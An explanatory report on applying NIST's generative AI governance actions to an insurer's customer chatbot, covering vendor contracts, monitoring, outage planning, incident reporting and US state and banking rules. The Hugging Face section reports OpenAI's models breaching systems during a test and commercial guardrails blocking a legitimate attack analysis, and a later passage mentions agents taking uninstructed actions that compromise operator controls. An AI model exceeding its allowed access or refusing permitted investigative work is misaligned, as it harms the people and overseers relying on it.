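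### In the contract

NIST divides the main contract terms between two actions. GV-6.1-004 covers content ownership, usage rights, quality, security and content provenance. GV-6.2-007 covers liability, changes to the system over time, notice of serious incidents, and SLAs for incident response and critical support. In the same action, NIST warns about unusual terms that might shift liability unexpectedly or help a vendor collect data without authorization.

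GV-6.1-006 adds a right to evaluate a supplier's "processes and standards". A vendor could satisfy that wording by handing over its written procedures, so the contract also lets the insurer test the chatbot with its own questions at any time.

The insurer has to decide when the vendor's deadline for reporting an incident starts to run. If it starts when the vendor confirms an incident, the insurer gets fewer false alarms but may learn of real incidents days later. The insurer asks for notice within 24 hours of a reasonable suspicion and accepts that some warnings will be false alarms.

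These terms bind the vendor. They do not bind the developer:

| Subject | What the vendor can promise | What depends on the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Customer data | Not to reuse transcripts | Whether the developer keeps what the vendor sends it |
| Evaluation | Access to the vendor's tests and procedures | Access to training data and internal test results |
| Model changes | 30 days' notice and time to retest | When a version changes or disappears |
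| Incident notice | A warning within 24 hours of suspicion | When the vendor first hears of a fault in the model |
| Availability | Staff on call and a repair time | Restoring the model itself |
| Liability | Compensation up to a limit | Any payment beyond what the vendor can afford |

None of the 17 actions suggests requiring a vendor to hold its own suppliers to the same duties. The closest is GV-6.2-007, which calls for notice of incidents "arising from third-party data and systems". This could cover the developer's model if the contract makes that explicit.

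The insurer can narrow the gap in three ways. It can require the vendor to obtain matching terms from the developer, though a small vendor may have no more bargaining power than the insurer. It can make the vendor liable for the developer's failures, but it could recover only as much as the vendor can pay. Or it can buy access to the model directly and have the vendor supply only the software around it. The insurer would then have a contract with each company, but would have to work out which one caused a fault. The insurer chooses to make the vendor liable, requires proof that the vendor is insured, and asks to see the developer's terms on data and notice.

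### In use

NIST suggests continuously monitoring third-party systems in deployment (GV-6.2-004). It also suggests assessing supplier risk according to how the system is used, which includes detecting anomalies and unauthorized changes (GV-6.1-005). A buyer can monitor a system's answers even though it usually cannot monitor the developer's servers.

Each night, the insurer asks the chatbot the same 200 questions, which it hides from the vendor so that nobody can tune the system to them. If the rate of unsupported answers rose from 1% to 5%, the expected number per test would go from 2 to 10, and a reviewer would probably notice. A rise to 1.5% would add only one, which is easy to mistake for chance. The nightly test can therefore catch a sudden breakdown, but detecting slow deterioration requires comparing results over several weeks.

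GV-6.1-008 concerns records of changes that third parties make to content, including sources, timestamps and metadata. Read literally, it doesn't cover changes to the model or its instructions, which are more likely to alter the chatbot's answers. The insurer logs both and runs a new approval test for each new model version.

The insurer also records incidents that involve the vendor or developer (GV-6.2-002) and measures how well it and its suppliers manage content provenance (GV-6.1-003), for which NIST suggests using incidents detected and response times. A low number of detected incidents could reflect either good suppliers or poor detection. Repeatedly learning of model changes from customers' complaints instead of from the vendor would be a clearer warning sign.

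### A four-hour outage

The chatbot handles 600 contacts an hour. Staff have the capacity to handle 90. If the chatbot fails for four hours, 2,400 customers make contact, staff deal with 360 of them and 2,040 are left waiting:

(600 − 90) × 4 = 2,040

When the chatbot returns, it can take all the new contacts while staff clear the backlog. At 90 contacts an hour, that will take them about 22.7 hours, or nearly three eight-hour shifts. The queue will also change as some customers give up and others try again by email or telephone.

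In one shift, staff can clear 8 × 90 = 720 contacts. With a purely manual fallback, the backlog grows by 510 an hour and reaches 720 after about 85 minutes. To clear any backlog within a shift, the insurer needs either a vendor that reliably restores service before then or another way to answer customers.

An availability percentage in the SLA is a poor substitute for a repair time. A vendor that promises 99.5% availability over a 30-day month could be down for 3.6 hours in a single outage without breaking the contract.

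The insurer has three main options for longer outages:

- **More staff.** It would need enough trained people to handle 200 contacts an hour, more than twice its present capacity. A four-hour outage would then leave a backlog of 1,600, which they could clear in eight hours.
- **A standby chatbot.** This would have to handle at least 330 contacts an hour to keep the four-hour backlog down to 720. It would need to run on a different foundation model and pass its own approval test.
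- **Sorting by urgency.** Staff would take only urgent cases, such as water coming through a ceiling, and other customers would get a form and a date for a reply. If one contact in eight is urgent, that makes 75 an hour, which staff can manage. If one in five is urgent, 120 people with an emergency will be waiting after four hours.

The insurer chooses sorting because a standby chatbot would double its testing for an event that may happen once or twice a year. This choice depends on the share of contacts that are urgent, so the insurer measures that share from its transcripts before relying on the plan. After a storm, both the share and the total number of contacts would rise, and the insurer might then need the standby chatbot as well.

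NIST recommends that the insurer document where it relies too heavily on a third party and identify fallbacks (GV-6.2-001), and that it test those fallbacks, which may include manual processing (GV-6.2-006). It also recommends that the insurer name an owner for the response plan, share the plan with the vendor and rehearse it regularly (GV-6.2-003). One useful rehearsal is to switch the chatbot off for an hour on a quiet morning and see whether staff can still answer questions they have not handled for months.

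GV-6.2-005 is harder for the insurer to follow. NIST suggests redundancy for data, including model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), but the developer doesn't hand over the weights. The insurer can keep copies of its policy documents, test questions and transcripts, and of the chatbot's instructions if the vendor agrees. It could use these to rebuild a similar service elsewhere, but not within four hours.

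### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a widely used online repository from which developers download models and datasets. On 16 July, the company reported unauthorized access to some internal datasets and service credentials in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It had found no evidence of tampering with public models but was still assessing whether the breach had affected customers' data. It advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its own models had caused the breach during an internal test.

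The intrusion lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to the timeline in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). It reached five customer datasets, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026). Customers had no public warning until a week after the intrusion began, and Hugging Face published its technical report on 27 July.

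Suppose the insurer had kept a test dataset on Hugging Face, and its vendor had downloaded an open model from there. From the inventory in GV-6.1-007, the insurer would have known on 16 July that it had something at risk. With a rehearsed response plan (GV-6.2-003), it would already have decided who could replace the tokens, and could have acted that day without waiting to learn whether its own data was involved. The actions would probably have helped most here.

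The inventory would have been less useful for the vendor's download. GV-6.1-007 covers third parties with access to the insurer's content, so the inventory would not list a repository that only supplied a component to the vendor. The insurer would have needed the bill of materials or prompt notice from the vendor.

Copies and version records (GV-6.2-005 and GV-6.1-008) would have let the vendor compare its model with the one on the site and keep working if the site had gone down. Hugging Face's finding about public models was reassuring, but Dubach cautions against reading such findings too broadly. For example, a supplier may show that no unauthorized package went out without showing that the intruder lacked the access to alter one. A customer with an independent copy can check for changes without relying on the supplier's findings.

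Other actions would have done little. Searching incident databases before purchase can only turn up past incidents. A right to evaluate Hugging Face would not have covered the tests at OpenAI that started the breach, and a contract with Hugging Face would not have made OpenAI liable. A customer could have monitored its own account, but not Hugging Face's internal systems.

A notice clause might have brought the first warning forward by a few days, but the companies could not have reported facts they did not yet have. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes how OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 20 July to revoke credentials that OpenAI had found. Hugging Face had already revoked them, and OpenAI realized only then that both companies were investigating the same incident. The insurer's contract should therefore require early notice, even if it is incomplete,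 followed by updates.

Hugging Face was also let down as a customer when the safety guardrails on commercial models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's, blocked its first attempt to analyze the attack. The guardrails could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on its own infrastructure. It now advises others to have such a model vetted and ready before an incident. This experience is a good argument for GV-6.2-006, but a buyer should also test a fallback on emergency tasks, not just everyday ones.

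### Who has to tell whom

On 14 May 2026, NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants from government, industry, academia and elsewhere. It published the findings that autumn as IR 8621, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), by which time it was writing "super intelligence" (SI) in place of "AI". The report covers attacks on these systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. NIST still considered the division of duties unsettled more than two years after the profile, and the report lists clarifying "coordination and responsibilities across model developers, deployers, and users" as future work.

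Some of the confusion comes from the word "reporting". NIST's workshop slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), use "incident reporting" to mean a formal notification to a designated government body or authority. A developer could make that notification promptly without telling the insurer. The insurer's contract should name the people the vendor must notify, not just require it to "report" incidents.

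*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published by NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, separates the recipients more clearly. Its ten voluntary practices include separate ones for coordinating with affected parties, notifying government and sharing information publicly. The practices are mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, although they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. They cover incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and compromises its operator's controls, so a chatbot that misreads a home insurance policy would probably not qualify.

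NIST plans to update SP 800-61, its guideline on responding to cybersecurity incidents, which was last revised in April 2025 (NIST, 2025). It also intends to explore new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents. *AI Incident Management*, NIST's opening slides for the workshop, proposes starting with cyberattacks on AI and with misuse and malfunction that cause harm, particularly to national security and public safety. Wrong answers about insurance cover are a lower priority, so for now the insurer has to settle these duties by contract.

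### A buyer with little leverage

All this assumes that suppliers will agree to the insurer's terms. A large model provider may offer every customer the same contract and refuse to show any of them its training data or internal tests. The insurer then cannot get the right to evaluate that GV-6.1-006 recommends, even if it asks.

*Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) examines the related question of whether a model's provider or the organization that deploys it should have the final say over what an AI system does. One argument for the provider is that it may know about hidden capabilities and failures that a customer has no means of finding. Wang cites two figures that suggest the customer's position is difficult. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose, fell from 58 to 40 in 2025. In an IBM survey, two-thirds of chief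 information and technology officers were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control.

Wang argues that the provider should decide whether a dangerous capability is fit for release, because it sees the evidence first. Whether a particular action goes ahead in the deployer's own business should be the deployer's decision, because it knows the circumstances and bears the consequences. When the capability and the action both carry serious risk, the provider and deployer should have to agree. Wang reads NIST's framework as strongly favoring the deployer, since it leaves risk tolerance and priorities to each organization.

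This division is reasonable, but it doesn't supply the missing information. The insurer may have the right to decide what its chatbot tells customers and still not know how often the model is wrong. Wang accepts that opacity is a reason for better disclosure by providers, which a single buyer cannot compel. Wang also favors a particular system for approving and recording agents' actions, and acknowledges that being close to it creates a risk of bias.

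The insurer still has several options that need no permission from the developer. It can test the finished chatbot without seeing inside the model, as it did before approval, but this testing can miss rare errors. If reviewers find no dangerous answers in 1,000, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at 95% confidence. At that rate, a chatbot handling 600 contacts an hour would give nearly two dangerous answers an hour.

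The insurer already stops the chatbot from deciding claims and could restrict it further, for instance to quoting the relevant policy passage. That would mean more work for staff, who already have little time.

Changing supplier is a stronger response. If the insurer ran an open-weight model on its own servers, it would control versions and hold a copy of the weights, and the developer could no longer withdraw the service. But the insurer would have to provide its own security and support, and it might know no more about the training data than before. Several smaller insurers could instead negotiate together for notice of model changes and a summary of test results, subject to competition law.

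If none of this works, the insurer can use the model for something less risky. Wang concedes that an organization with one supplier and only low-risk internal uses may be able to rely on the provider's own controls, at least for a time. The insurer could accept the developer's standard terms when it uses the model to draft staff announcements, but refuse them when the model would advise customers on their cover.

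## Showing that the recommendations were followed, and what that counts for

If a business partner asks the insurer whether it follows NIST's governance recommendations, a plain "yes" would mean very little. Some of the actions make sense only for companies that train models, and NIST does not certify anybody against the profile. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a set of slides from March 2026, distinguishes voluntary guidelines like the agency's own from standards, which a recognized body approves by consensus. It also lists conformity assessment, the formal checking of an organization against a standard, among the topics that need more scientific work or maturity before standardization. The partner therefore has to judge the claim by what the insurer says it has done.

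### What a sound claim contains

A useful claim lists the actions the organization chose and explains why it left out the rest. The insurer can leave out GV-1.3-003, on test plans for highly capable models, because it develops no models. If a supplier refuses to let the insurer evaluate anything, GV-6.1-006 still applies, so the insurer should mark it "not achieved" and note what it does instead. A skeptical reader should check the entries marked "not applicable" first.

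Each chosen action also needs a named owner, evidence marked with a date and version, and a test that the control works. In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) review research on accountability for language-model applications and observe that deployments routinely lack a named accountable actor and a traceable record of how a system produced an output. The date and version matter because a model update can make an earlier test result useless.

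The insurer's entry for its plan to halt the chatbot might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | GV-1.3-007, plan to halt a system that poses unacceptable risk (profile of July 2024) |
| Reason for choosing it | The chatbot is in the highest risk tier |
| Owner | Executive responsible for customer service |
| Control | The duty manager can switch the chatbot off within 10 minutes, at any hour |
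| Documents | Board minute of 8 September 2026 approving the plan; access list of 1 October |
| First test | Saturday 3 October, 21:40, no warning: 34 minutes, because the manager's password had expired. Fail |
| Repair and retest | Automatic password reminders; Saturday 17 October, no warning: 6 minutes. Pass |
| Not tested | Whether the telephone lines can take the extra calls |
| Next test | April 2027, or after any change of vendor |

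A policy that exists only on paper might read, "The company maintains a plan to halt any AI system that poses unacceptable risk." On 2 October the insurer could have produced that sentence, the board minute and an accurate access list, and its duty manager still could not have stopped the chatbot in time. The failed test also makes the entry more believable.

Human oversight is especially easy to claim on paper. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that the literature often invokes it without stating who reviews the output, what evidence they use, and what authority they have to overrule the system. An entry for any of the oversight actions should record all three.

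An outside reviewer doesn't have to repeat every test. Suppose the insurer claims 50 of the 58 actions, and 10 of those exist only on paper. If the reviewer picks 10 entries at random and repeats their tests, the chance of picking at least one of the bad ones is:

1 − C(40, 10)/C(50, 10) ≈ 92%

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. If just two of the 50 exist only on paper, the chance falls to 36%. A random sample will usually expose a widespread habit but can easily miss an isolated failure, so the reviewer should always check the approval and halting entries for top-tier systems.

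All of this depends on keeping the records. NIST suggests a retention policy that keeps the history of testing and of methods for tracing content (GV-1.5-003). It also suggests documenting the origin and history of training data and generated data (GV-1.2-001), and measuring how well provenance methods such as watermarks work (GV-4.3-001). The insurer keeps its test records for as long as a customer could still dispute the chatbot's advice. It restricts access to the transcripts because they contain personal data.

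### What a control mapping proves

Many companies already follow a catalog of security controls, such as the Secure Controls Framework, and would like to reuse that work. The framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) links actions in the profile to controls in the catalog and gives each link a type and a strength of up to 10. "Subset of" means that the control covers everything in the action. "Intersects with" means that the two overlap but each contains something the other lacks.

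Of the first 32 GOVERN actions (up to GV-4.1-002), 24 only intersect with controls, four are subsets of a control, and four have no applicable control. The last four cover the factors for risk tiers (GV-1.3-001), the contents of inventory entries (GV-1.6-003), the factors for decommissioning (GV-1.7-002) and the adjustment of roles (GV-3.2-002). All four are lists of things to consider, and they contain much of the detail specific to generative AI, such as users' emotional entanglement. A company that relied on the catalog alone would probably miss that detail.

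Some of the overlaps are slight. The mapping pairs GV-1.3-004, on consulting stakeholder communities, with a steering committee of the company's own executives. It pairs the go/no-go thresholds of GV-1.3-002 with performance measures for the security program. A company could satisfy those controls by reporting every month on how quickly it patches its servers, and still have no go/no-go threshold for its chatbot.

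Even when a recommendation is mapped as a subset of a control with the maximum strength, meeting the control does not necessarily show that the recommendation was followed. For example, GV-2.1-004, on involving national security professionals, is mapped entirely within a general control on having effective AI risk policies. An assessor could accept a company's policies under that control without asking whether anyone had spoken to such a professional.

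A mapping compares two documents, so it can show an organization where to look for evidence it already has, but not whether the organization operates a control or whether that control works on generative AI.

### The Texas defence

Texas gives the profile an explicit role in law. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since 1 January 2026, mostly prohibits intentional misconduct, such as deploying an AI system with the intent to encourage suicide or crime or to discriminate unlawfully. Only the attorney general can sue for violations, and must first give written notice and 60 days to cure the violation. Penalties then range from $10,000 to $200,000 per violation, plus up to $40,000 for each day it continues.

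Under Section 552.105(e)(2), a defendant is not liable if it discovers the violation in any of four ways:

- feedback from a developer, deployer or other person who believes a violation has occurred
- testing, including red-teaming
- following guidelines set by state agencies
- an internal review process, if the defendant "substantially complies with the most recent version" of NIST's profile or another recognized AI risk framework

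The profile matters only for the last of these. A company that follows all 58 GOVERN actions but never discovers its violation gets no protection from this provision, and a company that discovers its violation by red-teaming does not need to follow a NIST framework. Jackson Walker's *Texas 89th Legislature*, a law firm's summary, omits the internal review, so readers could wrongly conclude that compliance is a complete defence.

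Suppose a property company's internal review finds that one manager set up a screening system to reject tenants of a particular religion. The company could use the defence if its compliance was substantial. The defence is probably most useful in cases like this, where one employee had an intent the company did not know about, because it is otherwise hard to "discover" one's own intentions. Any defendant in the attorney general's action can raise the defence, whether it developed or deployed the system.

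The chapter does not define substantial compliance. It doesn't set a number of actions, require an outside assessor or specify whether the discovery must come before the attorney general's notice. A court would have to decide these points, and the dated entries described above would be far better evidence than a policy. The entries would also help before a case reaches court. After a complaint, the attorney general can demand a system's performance metrics, its known limitations and a description of how the company monitors it. To cure a violation, a company must provide documents showing how it did so and make any necessary changes to its internal policies.

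The defence is of little use to the insurer. A wrong answer about burst pipes is not among the prohibited acts, and the ban on discrimination does not apply to an insurer's insurance services if the insurer is already subject to insurance law on unfair discrimination or unfair practices. If a customer sues over the wrong answer under another law, the defence does not apply.

### Colorado's repeal

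Colorado had planned to give the AI RMF a larger role. Its 2024 AI Act would have required companies that used AI for consequential decisions to take reasonable care, and Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that they could have demonstrated this care with a risk management program consistent with the AI RMF. The act never took effect. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that drops the duty of care, the risk management program, the annual impact assessments and the affirmative defences, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*.

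The replacement law is about disclosure. Developers must give deployers documentation, and deployers must notify consumers and explain adverse outcomes, as the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026) sets out. An inventory and good supplier records would make both duties easier to meet, but a company gets no legal credit for having followed NIST in compiling them. The law probably doesn't cover the insurer's chatbot, because the chatbot isn't allowed to decide claims, but it might well cover a system that recommended which claims to reject.

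On 20 November 2026, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave 1 January 2027 as the starting date. Two things could delay it. Davis Polk notes that the attorney general must finish the rules first, and *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) mentions a pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI. The October draft of the rules kept the January date, and the state promised to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". The US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) objected that this promise does not bind future enforcement and asked for at least twelve months after the final rules.

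### Bank examiners

On 4 November, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework to help its examiners evaluate how banks use AI. The framework has sixteen components, but the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against these components, as Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports. The framework also sets no enforceable standards.

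Examiners may still ask about these matters, and a bank that has followed the profile will be able to answer most of their questions. The left-hand column below draws on the summary in Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

| What a bank may have in place | Closest GOVERN action |
|---|---|
| A complete inventory, linked to owners and provenance | GV-1.6-001 and 003 |
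| Risk classification by consequences and autonomy | GV-1.3-001 |
| Authority to approve a system at each important stage | GV-1.3-002 |
| Tested arrangements for suspension and recovery | GV-1.3-007, GV-6.2-003 and 006 |
| Accountable executives and an owner for each use | None |

The most important difference is in the last row, where the OCC's framework covers the profile's gap on executive responsibility.

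The OCC groups vendor risk with testing and internal audit as components that provide evidence that controls still work. A supplier's promise in a contract would be weak evidence of that. Morrison Foerster adds that banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of their model checks where they rely on third-party or continuously updated models. Under separate guidance on suppliers that the OCC and three other agencies proposed in September, banks would remain liable for what their providers do when performing regulated banking activities, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

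The executive summary of the OCC's framework does not mention NIST. Its footnotes cite a federal statute, an executive order and the OCC's own bulletin on model risk. The framework sets no standards, so a bank couldn't earn formal credit under it for following the profile anyway. In practice, following the profile makes the bank's conversation with its examiner shorter and less awkward. The insurer doesn't get this benefit because the OCC does not supervise insurers.

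### The profile's standing under later federal policy

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. This removed the instruction under which NIST had finished the profile, but the document had never bound private companies, so its legal force did not change. NIST still described the AI RMF as "detailed voluntary guidance" in its March 2026 slides.

In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI RMF. The instruction does not name the profile, but NIST could apply it there too. The GOVERN actions most likely to change would be GV-1.3-001, which includes information integrity and uneven effects on different groups among the factors for risk tiers, and GV-1.3-006, which mentions risks to public information and democratic processes. Nothing in the GOVERN tables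 obviously relates to climate change. Even if NIST deleted the references to uneven effects, an insurer would have good reason to keep testing for them, because insurance law prohibits unfair discrimination.

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their official communications. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the new term covers the same systems because the order uses the existing statutory definition of AI. Dickey adds that nobody has to rewrite existing regulations or contracts, but expects organizations to work with both terms. The insurer could state in its policies that "AI" includes anything a federal agency calls "SI", and search for both terms when it checks for new guidance.

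NIST's pages do not show a finished revision. The March slides quote "AI RMF 1.0" and do not mention a new version. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page last updated on 30 September 2026, lists the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its old name, with a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. A revision could still have appeared in October or November. A company that wants to use the Texas defence should check for a newer profile at each internal review, because the statute refers to the most recent version. If NIST reissued the profile with "super intelligence" in its title, lawyers might dispute whether it was still the document the statute names, though the option of using another recognized framework makes this less of a concern.

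### Adoption and effect

Useful evidence would show how many organizations carry out the GOVERN actions and whether those organizations have fewer incidents. The review by Chaturvedi and colleagues suggests that evidence in the wider field is weak. They searched five databases for work from January 2022 to March 2026, found 4,512 records and included 122 primary studies. They mapped the accountability mechanisms in those studies onto the AI RMF, the profile and other instruments. Most of the mechanisms had arguments in their favor but no measurements. Technical studies measured hallucination and bias, but governance studies did not measure oversight or redress, and the field had no shared metrics for accountability.

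The review did not count users of the profile or compare their incidents, so it can't show whether the 58 actions work. It does suggest that this would be hard to measure, because a company with a written policy and a company with a tested control could both answer "yes" on an adoption survey.

Incident counts can also mislead. Suppose a company has 40 incidents a year and notices 10 of them. It then adopts the actions on monitoring and reporting, and the next year it has 30 incidents and notices 18. Its recorded incidents have risen by 80% even though actual incidents have fallen by a quarter. A fair study would need a measure of incidents that doesn't depend on the company's own reporting, such as the same hidden test questions put to every company's system before and after it adopted the actions.
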